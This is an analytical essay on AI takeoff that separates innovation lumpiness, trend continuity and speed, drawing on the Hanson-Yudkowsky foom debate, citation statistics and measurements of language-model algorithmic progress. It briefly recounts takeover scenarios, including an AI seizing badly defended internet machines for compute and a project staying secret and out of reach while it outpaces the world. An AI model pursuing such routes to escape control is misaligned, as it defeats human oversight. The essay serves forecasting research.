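# Lumpiness, Continuity and Speed in Arguments about AI Takeoff

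## The three claims and the debate they come from

AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and the changes in the world that accompany it. In 1965, before the phrase was in use, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, quotes his definition in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* when introducing this feedback loop.

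It matters whether an AI takeoff gives governments decades or days to respond, and whether anyone sees it coming. Some plans for keeping AI safe also have weaker systems supervise slightly stronger ones, which works only if the steps between systems stay small. People have therefore argued for years about how a takeoff would go, and they tend to conflate three claims: that a few large innovations will supply most of the progress, that capability will jump above its earlier trend, and that the takeoff will happen quickly.

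The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives a typical description of a "fast" takeoff as a sudden one, in which perhaps a single key insight carries AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. This scenario is coherent, but it combines three claims, about the size of an insight, the shape of the progress curve and how long the takeoff lasts. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

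### A measure for each claim

An innovation, in what follows, is one identifiable change in method that improves AI, such as a new architecture or a new training recipe. Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations. Progress made of many small ones is granular. To put a number on it, list the innovations of some period by the size of their contributions, largest first, and ask what share of the total gain the top few supply:

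$$L_k = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_k}{G}$$

Here $g_1$ is the largest contribution, $g_2$ the next largest, and $G$ the sum of all of them. Suppose an index of AI capability gains 100 points in a decade. If twenty innovations supplied five points each, the top three account for 15% of the gain. If one innovation supplied 60 points and twenty others supplied two each, the top three account for 64%. Where innovations multiply each other's effects, we have to add the logarithms of their effects instead. For example, one tenfold improvement and two twofold ones together make a fortyfold improvement, and the tenfold one accounts for about 62% of the total logarithm.

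Continuity is the degree to which a measured curve stays close to what its own past would have predicted. The standard way to measure a departure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden progress in many technologies. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* the size of a jump is the number of years of progress it represents at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually went by:

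$$J = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

The two $y$ values are the new and the previous reading, the two $t$ values are their dates, and $r$ is the earlier yearly rate. In the group's example, a metric at 600 units has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise is a hundred years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Extrapolating the old trend to 610 units, taking the excess of 190, and dividing by two gives the same answer. For a metric that grows exponentially, the same calculation works with doublings. If something doubles every two years and then grows eightfold in one year, it has made six years of progress in one, a jump of five years.

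Under this measure, a metric that stays flat for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has not jumped, because it ends up back on its trend. The result also depends on which trend the analyst fits and which metric they choose. AI Impacts generally used linear or exponential trends, chosen by judgment, and reserved "robust" for clear departures from an established pattern. A new cotton gin could greatly increase the cotton ginned per worker while hardly changing the value of cotton, so nobody can check the claim that "progress in ginning was discontinuous" without knowing which metric it refers to.

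Speed is the calendar time AI takes to get from one level of capability to another, so a claim about speed has to state both levels. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Because these levels describe what AI could automate, the measure excludes delays in adoption, such as a hospital taking five years to buy a diagnostic system. Assuming no discontinuity, the essay estimates about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five years.

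### What a jump leaves open

An invented example shows how little we can infer from one of these numbers about the others. An index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. Half a year after the last reading, a developer releases a new model, and the index rises by 30 points instead of the 5 that the trend predicted. The extra 25 points would have taken two and a half years at the earlier rate, so the release represents a jump of two and a half years.

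The release's 30-point jump on the index may have come from one innovation, such as a new training recipe, or from thirty tweaks worth a point each that the developer shipped together. The largest innovation supplied 100% of the gain in the first case and about 3% in the second. The index would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the release, for instance by removing the changes one at a time and testing again.

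The jump is also a poor guide to how long takeoff will last. Suppose takeoff means the climb from 150 to 350 points on this index, and the release took the index from 100 to 130. After this same jump of two and a half years, the climb will take twenty years if progress goes back to 10 points a year, but two years if the new model is good enough at research to raise the rate to 100 points a year.

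A jump does affect speed modestly. If it had come in the middle of the climb and the old rate had then resumed, the climb would have taken 17.5 years instead of 20, saving only the time those points would have taken at the old rate. By comparison, a curve with no jump, whose rate starts at 10 points a year and grows steadily by half each year, covers the 200 points in about five and a half years. An observer who had already seen the acceleration in the data could have predicted the whole curve.

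AI Impacts would consider a jump of two and a half years tiny. It calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. An older AI Impacts explanation used a smaller example, a 2007 rise in the strength of chess programs worth a little over five years. Lower thresholds are probably more useful for AI, since two and a half years can separate models of very different ability. A ten-year threshold would exclude many jumps that people in the takeoff debate would call sudden.

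### Jumps, changes of slope and the word "continuous"

In the invented case, the extra 25 points came all at once, which is a jump in level. A trend can also change slope, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. For example, the rate can rise from 10 points a year to 20 and stay there, with no sudden gain on any day. A forecaster who keeps using the old trend is then 10 points too low after one year and 50 too low after five. With the jump, the forecast is 25 points too low immediately, and the error stays that size.

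On a graph with few data points, a jump and a change to faster growth look alike. Suppose nobody measures the index until five years after its growth rises from 10 to 20 points a year. It has gained 100 points, which is ten years of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives a jump of five years even though the index rose steadily. With monthly readings, the first one after the change would be only one month ahead of the trend. AI Impacts used a rule of thumb to account for new growth modes, keeping the expected rate after one surprising reading but starting a new, faster trend after two in a row.

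The Egyptian pyramids show why such a rule is needed. Katja Grace (2020), writing for AI Impacts, describes the Pyramid of Djoser as a discontinuity in the height of structures. The Meidum Pyramid, next in the record, also counts as a large discontinuity by the formula, but Grace did not call it robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser. She interprets the more basic event as a change in the growth rate that began with Djoser, and says this is common.

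Many people in the takeoff debate use "discontinuity" for both a jump in capability and a jump in its rate of change, which makes the word ambiguous. For example, a diagram of takeoff in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has two turning points, one when AI reaches the human baseline and one at a "crossover" after which AI does most of the work of improving itself. The curve steepens at both points but need not jump at either. A reader who hears that Bostrom drew a discontinuous takeoff may well picture a sudden jump in capability, when the diagram shows capability starting to grow faster.

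The opposite word, "continuous", causes as much trouble. In mathematics, a function is continuous if its graph has no breaks, and nearly any takeoff passes that test. A system that went from human level to vastly superhuman in one second would still pass through every level in between. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in a wiki of AI safety terms, notes that even so-called hard takeoffs, the most abrupt kind, can be modeled as continuous functions. The test can also count predictable progress as discontinuous. If a company released one model every January, each exactly 10 points better than the last, anybody could predict its progress, but the graph of its best model's score would have a break at every release.

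So "continuous" in this debate means roughly "what you would have expected from the past trend", which depends on how far back the trend goes. Someone who had extended the growth of the eighteenth century through the nineteenth would have badly underestimated the Industrial Revolution. Yet world output over the last ten thousand years fits fairly well on a single hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the Industrial Revolution roughly follows that curve. Two people can therefore agree on every data point and still disagree about whether progress was continuous. They are better off stating their forecasts before new data comes in.

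### The debate of 2008

Most of the vocabulary comes from an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared a blog in 2008. Their posts and a live debate from 2011 make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the event he expected, in which a single AI improves itself until it is far more capable than anything else in the world.

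On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky spelled out the claim that the increase would be fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, happening in one place while the rest of the world stayed behind. He wrote that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson thought the world economy might speed up enormously, but he doubted that one small team could outrun everybody else. Later summaries often describe him, misleadingly, as expecting AI to be slow.

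Lumpiness came into the debate as part of that doubt. In a post of 16 November, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design": the more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the more it varies between firms. The post did not say that lumpy progress makes overall progress faster, and nothing in the mechanism requires it. Hanson thought, based on past innovation, that most of the value lies in small improvements.

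Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) combines several mechanisms to argue that "AI go FOOM". The main one is feedback. Savings grow linearly if a bond pays constant interest, but exponentially if the interest buys more bonds. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that rewrites its own methods would likewise either peter out or take off, with little room in between. The post also gives three other possible sources of sudden progress. A mind might become far more powerful when it gains its last missing part, an insight might make a whole field of problems solvable, or a slowly improving AI might get thousands of times more computing power by taking over badly defended machines on the internet. The missing part and the insight are cases of lumpiness. The seized computers would produce a jump without any innovation in AI methods, and feedback mainly affects speed. The post treats all of these as support for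 the same conclusion.

Ten days into December, Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to state the core of their disagreement. Hanson described the scenario as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, within about a week, which he found far beyond what growth economists or most AI researchers would accept. Yudkowsky replied that the week was not essential and that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. He reasoned that the difference is small to an AI, since a 2-gigahertz processor performs about $10^{15}$ consecutive operations in a week and about $10^{17}$ in two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard-of. With the one-week limit dropped, the remaining question was whether one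 project could stay ahead and out of reach.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in their live debate in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. Yudkowsky guessed on stage that there would be about ten more major insights, definitely not one and not a thousand. Hanson again granted that the world as a whole could grow very quickly. The audience favoured the motion 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more were undecided.

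### Later attempts to sort the question

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* dropped most of this vocabulary and classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human capability to greatly exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These classes have the advantage of measuring only speed. By this measure, the two-year foom that Yudkowsky was willing to defend is only moderate. Critics have objected that the interval should be measured by how much AI safety work people can fit into it, rather than in hours or years. That may well be a better guide to what to worry about, but such work is much harder to measure than time.

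According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up some of Hanson's gradualist arguments and added his own. He included a test based on how quickly world output doubles, and still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. By 2020 about a dozen definitions of takeoff were in circulation. Most differed in three ways, which were whether one project pulls away from the rest, how much calendar time passes, and whether economic growth stays on its earlier curve. Some fitted none of these well, such as a proposal to measure takeoff by the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out.

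*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is a more systematic attempt, from a project that tried to map the whole argument about AI risk as a diagram of linked questions. The post splits "will takeoff be fast?" into four questions. Will feedback from AI to AI research make capability grow at an ever-increasing rate over a wide range? Leaving self-improvement aside, will there be a sudden jump around human-level AI? How fast will the economy grow once such AI is mature? Will many systems of similar power exist, or only a few? The post fills in the answers for three participants and an imagined sceptic.

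| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive feedback | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

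Christiano and Hanson both expect no jump, but they also expect growth far faster than people are used to in an economy that doubles every couple of decades. The sceptic agrees with Hanson on three of the four questions and disagrees only about growth. A single scale from "slow" to "fast" can't represent these combinations of views.

The scheme keeps some of the old overlap. It describes a discontinuity both as a very sudden jump and as "a phase change caused by a significantly quicker rate of improvement", so a change of slope could count as one. Lumpiness is missing from the four questions but appears further back, as the number of breakthroughs that remain before human-level AI. "Few" means at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine lesser breakthroughs, and the middle category runs to nine paradigms and a hundred lesser breakthroughs. The post assumes that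 all breakthroughs are about the same size, so that having fewer left makes the last one larger and a jump more likely. It describes this as a simplification, but the inference depends heavily on it, because if sizes differ widely, the last of fifty remaining breakthroughs may still be the largest.

The fourth question in the scheme, how many systems will be comparably powerful, is about concentration, meaning how far one developer leads the others in capability. Hanson asked this question in 2008. It is separate from lumpiness, continuity and speed, although all three can affect the answer. In the invented case, the model that beat the trend by 25 points could belong to a company whose rivals need two years to catch up, or five companies could have released equally good models in the same month after reading the same published paper. The index of the best available model would be the same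 either way. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump as strong evidence for concentration, since one project will presumably get there first, but allows that even an intelligence explosion could speed up every project alike. Forethought adds that concentration depends heavily on what the feedback loop includes. A loop that includes chip-making and heavy industry would spread power among the countries and firms that own the factories.

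## How large individual innovations are

In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson used locomotives to support his view that small improvements supply most of the value in innovation. The performance of the best locomotive in service hasn't risen perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total rise. Hanson's explanation was that a big idea usually needs many small matching ones before it is much use, so its benefits arrive gradually. A more powerful engine, for example, does a railway little good until someone strengthens the track and improves the brakes.

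Hanson thinks innovation usually comes in many small steps, in computer science and AI as elsewhere, but he allows exceptions. He counts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where big innovations supplied much of the value. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* also describes changes in the process of innovation itself as very lumpy, with at least four huge ones so far. On his view, a single impressive result, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should hardly change anyone's estimate of the usual size of innovations, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence about the usual size of earthquakes.

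In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether advances in AI vary in size much more than advances in other fields. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if AI advances do vary more, citations should be spread more unequally among AI papers than among papers in other fields. Citations seemed to follow nearly the same distribution in every field, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern.

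### The citation curve

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, produced the curve that Hanson relied on. They took papers published in 1999 in fields as different as allergy, astronomy and aerospace engineering, and counted how often other papers cited each one. The raw counts depended heavily on the field. Papers in developmental biology averaged about 39 citations, and papers in aerospace engineering fewer than six. Radicchi and colleagues then divided each paper's count $c$ by the average $c_0$ for its field and year:

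$$c_f = \frac{c}{c_0}$$

An aerospace paper with 20 citations scores about 3.5 on this measure, while a developmental biology paper with 100 scores 2.6. After the adjustment, the curves for all the fields nearly coincided. Radicchi and colleagues also looked at papers from 1990 and 2004 in three of the fields, and the shape stayed the same.

That shape is close to a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when we plot the logarithm of the citations. The variance $\sigma^2$ of that logarithm measures how unequally citations are spread among the papers. The best fit for all fields together was 1.3, and most individual fields fell between 1.0 and 1.5. For 704 papers in cybernetics, the field in the study closest to AI, the variance was also 1.3. Hanson would have predicted this, although those papers are more than a decade older than the deep learning boom.

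Whether a curve like this counts as lumpy depends on how many papers we include in the top group. The most-cited of the 7,399 astronomy papers had 1,028 citations, only about 0.6% of the field's total. But in a lognormal distribution with a variance of 1.3, the top tenth of papers get about 44% of all citations, and the bottom half get about 13%. Real citations match this well. *The skewness of science in 219 sub-fields and a number of aggregates* (Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues, 2011) found that 9 to 10% of 3.7 million articles received about 44% of the citations.

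Hanson describes citations as not very lumpy, because most papers get few citations and the handful of top papers hold a small share of the total. He is right that no single paper dominates a field, but a minority of papers still gets nearly half of the citations. *Lumpiness*, another entry in Issawiki, objects that such a distribution already seems lumpy, and that Yudkowsky's argument might work with a typical amount of lumpiness. If so, showing that AI is about as lumpy as other fields would not refute that argument.

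Fields also resemble each other less closely than they first appeared to. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the test on 184 fields and about 750,000 papers. Across all fields, a tenth of papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If citations relative to the average followed the same distribution in every field, roughly a tenth of each field's papers would exceed that level. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood as materials. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone.

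Much of the difference came from papers that nobody had cited, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with the roughly 14 expected. But fields that deviated in 1999 tended to deviate in the same direction in 1994, so the remaining differences were partly stable. Broad areas of research also differ. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) found that the top tenth of papers from 2010 held 40.6% of the citation impact in agricultural sciences and 68.5% in the humanities.

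*Science of science* (2022) describes a better way to make the curves coincide, which Radicchi and Castellano found later. They divided each citation count by a number $a$ and raised the result to a power $\alpha$, estimating both separately for each field. This works for nearly all fields, but it can't support Hanson's argument. Raising citations to a power multiplies the spread of their logarithms by that power. So if two fields need different powers before their curves match, one field's citations were more unequal than the other's, and the adjustment has removed the difference Hanson wanted to look for.

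### From citations to the size of advances

Even if all fields had the same citation curve, the sizes of their advances might be distributed differently. Hanson conceded that researchers might cite an advance according to its rank within its own field rather than its size, which could produce the same curve in every field.

If citations depended only on an advance's rank within its field, two fields could differ in lumpiness and still have identical citation curves. The largest of a hundred advances might be worth ten times as much as the typical one in one field and a thousand times as much in another, but in both fields the top advance would get, say, 500 citations, the next 400, and so on down the list. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked like this, and said he would want clear evidence that fields vary in lumpiness.

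Or the curve may mostly reflect how attention spreads. In *Science and Facebook*, Néda, Varga and Biró (2017) counted the shares of each of more than 150,000 posts from 16 Facebook pages, including those of CNN, NASA and Cristiano Ronaldo. When they divided the counts by the average, the results followed the same curve as scientific citations. They reproduced the curve with a simple model in which the number of posts or papers grows exponentially and each item attracts further attention in proportion to what it already has. The model does not include quality. Radicchi and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in elections, where candidates' votes fit a lognormal curve with a variance of about 1.1.

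*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) gives Hanson some support. Its model separates a paper's "fitness", an appeal to readers that is mostly fixed at publication, from the snowballing that happens when authors find papers in one another's reference lists. Among papers published in 1984 in physics, mathematics and economics, Golosovsky found very similar distributions of fitness, while the snowballing varied by discipline. So snowballing alone may not explain the common shape of citation distributions. But Golosovsky inferred fitness from the citations themselves, and a paper can appeal to readers for reasons other than the size of its advance, such as being a useful survey or introducing a widely needed dataset.

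The test would be hard to run on recent AI. Hanson thought that even if machine learning had become lumpy only in the previous five years, there should be enough data to tell. But Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more over three years of citations than over ten, so an unusual citation curve for new papers would be weak evidence. The result would also depend on which papers are chosen. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) compares two computing journals whose articles from 1997 to 1999 had the same median of eight citations. The mean was 26 in one journal and 13 in the other, because a few articles in the first were cited far more heavily.

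I would therefore give the citation argument little weight in either direction.

Hanson himself suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. Researchers can now measure the size of an AI innovation more directly by removing it from a system and measuring how much worse the system gets.

### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured individual innovations in language models, the systems behind chatbots, by their compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and an innovation's gain is the factor $f$ by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance.

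The experiments started from a small Transformer, the type of network that nearly all current language models use. Gundlach and colleagues swapped one modern component at a time for an older alternative, retrained the model, and recorded how much compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A better arrangement of the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in a manageable range cut it by a factor of 1.87, a newer rule for adjusting the network during training by 1.67, and a new way of representing word order by 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking these adjustments as training proceeds made a difference of less than 5%.

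The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern system would have been 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The second shortfall is less certain, because the measured gain rises to 2.7 when it is read off individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

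So far this looks like Hanson's picture, apart from the switch to the Transformer. The scaling runs changed it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers for the Transformer, and fitted a curve to the prediction error $L$ of each:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$, which sets how fast the rest of the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal gives the gain from switching:

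$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, that advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a high level of error to a factor of 29 at a lower one. The Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer, so the smaller improvements seem to give about the same gain at any scale.

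Changing how developers divide their compute between model size and training text also matters more at large scale. In an influential 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for bigger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from this correction, assuming that developers had followed each study's advice in turn.

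They then extended their results to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. They also included a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
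| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together, these changes produce a gain of about 3,360 times, and two of them account for 88% of it on a log scale. By the previous section's measure, this progress is extremely lumpy.

### How far to trust the large figures

The figures of 352 and 3,360 are extrapolations. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, objects that the study extrapolates its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curve fixed at a point inside the experiments, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper extrapolated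 to a larger budget and had a total above 20,000.

The ranking of the innovations is more robust than the totals, because the same two changes supplied most of the gain in all of these checks. Gundlach and colleagues also cite two other estimates of the gain from switching to the Transformer, 60 times and 20 to 50 times, both far larger than any gain they measured for the smaller changes. However, researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap.

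A more basic problem is that the study covers only a few well-known innovations, which exaggerates the largest one's share of the gain. An earlier statistical estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. If that factor came entirely from small innovations missing from the study, the two big changes would still account for about 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The factor could also come from better training data or an error in one of the estimates.

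*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists further omissions, including methods that let models handle long texts, software that uses chips more efficiently, and the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. It takes roughly thirteen gains of 1.2 times to match one of 10 times, so even with his figures, whether large or small gains contribute more depends on how rare the large ones are.

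### What counts as one innovation

All of these shares depend on how we separate one innovation from the next. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers dominates the table when it is counted as one innovation, but it replaced a whole design, with many parts that researchers could have listed separately. The same progress would look more granular if it were split into a dozen parts.

Dividing a total efficiency gain fairly among individual innovations is difficult because the value of each depends on what else is in the system. Suppose a model needs twice as much compute without change A, twice as much without change B, and three times as much without both. The first change added reduces compute by a factor of 1.5, and the second by a factor of two. Removing each change separately from the finished system measures both as if they had been added last, so the separate gains multiply to four when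 the true total is three. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T, Ford's early mass-produced car, into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the original, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of an innovation also depends on the baseline. The Chinchilla correction is a 3.7-fold gain for a developer who had followed the 2020 advice, but no gain for one who had ignored it. Gundlach and colleagues give another example, a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

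Even that factor of two may hold only for a particular amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of the mixture-of-experts gain, one putting it at 7 times for $10^{22}$ operations and the other at 20 times for $10^{20}$. Both found that the gain grows with scale. Their estimates conflict, but either would make a modest entry in the table a large one. With a gain of 7, three changes would account for about 97% of the total logarithm.

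A later experiment shows how much the choice of units can matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, treating each year's recipe as one unit and each collection as another. Over the whole period, better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and better data a 12.0-fold gain, measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests. The data gain came from many separate changes in how people collected, extracted and filtered web pages, but someone who counts "better data" as a single innovation could report that it supplied about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

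Here too the gains overlapped. Multiplying 3.7 by 12.0 gives 44, but the combined yearly gain that Patel and Han measured compounds to only about 15 over six years. They also warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which can learn from poor text as well as good. Their baseline is GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019, so their measurements start after the largest innovation in the Gundlach study.

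## How large innovations can add up to a smooth curve

Even if the largest estimates for the Transformer are right, and one design change supplied most of a decade's gains in efficiency, a graph of AI capability over that decade could still be smooth. Whether it is smooth depends on how often innovations arrive and how quickly each one takes effect.

### A model of random steps

Put capability on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps multiply it by equal factors. Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and each raises log capability by the same amount $s$. If $N$ of them arrive in a year, that year's growth is $sN$. When events happen independently at a constant average rate, like calls reaching a switchboard, the variance of their number equals its mean. So $N$ has a mean of $\lambda$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which gives

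$$\text{mean growth} = \lambda s, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{\lambda}, \qquad \text{relative roughness} = \frac{s\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

The standard deviation is the typical distance between one year's growth and the average, and relative roughness is that distance as a fraction of the average. The step size $s$ cancels out of this fraction. If every innovation were twice as large but innovations arrived just as often, progress would be twice as fast and its relative roughness would stay the same.

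Larger innovations make the curve rougher only when fewer of them produce the same total growth. Suppose capability grows by an average of 1 a year on a natural-log scale, which means it multiplies by about 2.7. If that growth comes from an average of a hundred innovations a year worth 0.01 each, the standard deviation of annual growth is 0.1, so growth in most years falls between 0.9 and 1.1. If it comes from an average of one innovation a year worth 1, the standard deviation is 1. About 37% of years have no progress, and about 26% have two or more innovations.

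The same process looks smoother over longer periods, because more steps fall into each one. Over $T$ years the relative roughness is $1/\sqrt{\lambda T}$. An average of one large step a year produces a total of 10 over a decade, give or take 3.2. Over a century the relative roughness falls to 0.1, the same as for a hundred small steps in one year.

The model also limits how large a jump one innovation can cause. At the average rate of growth, a step of size $s$ represents $s/(\lambda s) = 1/\lambda$ years of progress, and the measure in the first section subtracts the time since the previous reading. With one innovation a year, no single step can put the curve more than a year ahead. A single innovation can produce the ten-year jump that AI Impacts calls substantial only if innovations of its kind come less than once a decade.

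Real innovations differ in size. Writing $E$ for an average over all of them, the relative roughness becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\frac{E[s^2]}{E[s]^2}}$$

If the sizes of advances were spread as unequally as citations, with a variance of 1.3 in their logarithms, the second factor would be about 1.9. A hundred advances a year would then give a roughness of 0.19 instead of 0.1, which is still fairly smooth. But if one innovation a year, on average, were worth 0.5 and ninety-nine others shared the remaining 0.5, the roughness would be 0.5 with the same number of innovations.

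### Averaging over many fields

Many curves in the takeoff debate combine many fields. Suppose there are 25 fields, such as translation, chess and drug design, and each independently gets an average of one innovation a year, worth 1. Progress within each field is as uneven as in the single-step case. An index that averages all 25 still grows by an average of 1 a year, but the standard deviation of its yearly growth is $1/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.2.

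The index is smoother because an innovation worth 1 in its own field adds only 0.04 to the average. In a typical year, one innovation supplies all the progress in chess, so someone who follows only chess would correctly call progress very lumpy. The top three innovations of a typical year supply about 12% of the index's gain. Much of the apparent conflict between large innovations and smooth totals goes away once people say which total they are comparing the innovations with.

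Economists have used this kind of averaging for decades. In *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, Grossman and Helpman (1989) modelled an economy in which every product improves in random steps and some get ahead of others. They assumed a continuum of industries, in effect infinitely many, so the randomness averages out entirely and the economy as a whole grows at a constant rate.

### Innovations that take effect gradually

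Averaging can't smooth out an innovation that accounts for most of the total, as the switch to the Transformer does in the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues. The curve then stays smooth only if the innovation's effect is spread over time.

Part of a large innovation's effect may come early, from cruder versions of it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually produce the worse version first. He added that AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that had already changed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's test is based on world output, which he expects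 to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

The argument fits technologies that work fairly well with some parts missing. Suppose a machine has ten parts and each raises its performance by 25%. The complete machine performs about 9.3 times as well as one with none of these parts, and a machine that lacks only one performs 80% as well as the complete machine. As engineers find the parts, performance climbs in ten moderate steps. A historian who looks only at the first and last machines might conclude that a single invention improved performance ninefold.

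Something like this happened with the Transformer. Its central idea is attention, a way for a network to pick out the relevant words elsewhere in a text. Researchers had added attention to older kinds of machine translation network three years before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer dropped the older machinery and combined attention with several other ideas. So some of the gain came before the Transformer, which usually gets the credit.

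Christiano's argument depends on the worse version being easier to build and nearly as useful. Either premise can fail without the other. The second fails for a device whose parts do nothing until all of them are in place. There must also be enough people trying, or nobody will bother to build the worse version. Even if these conditions hold, the argument doesn't establish how much earlier the worse version arrives. If the slightly worse AI arrives a week before the better one, progress is continuous in Christiano's sense but still extremely fast, so his forecast of a four-year doubling needs further support.

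A new method can also start out worse than the one it will replace. The arquebus, a long gun of the fifteenth century, did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and later rifles improved on it over centuries. The gun was a new kind of weapon and owed little to the crossbow, yet the power of the best available weapon rose without an obvious break.

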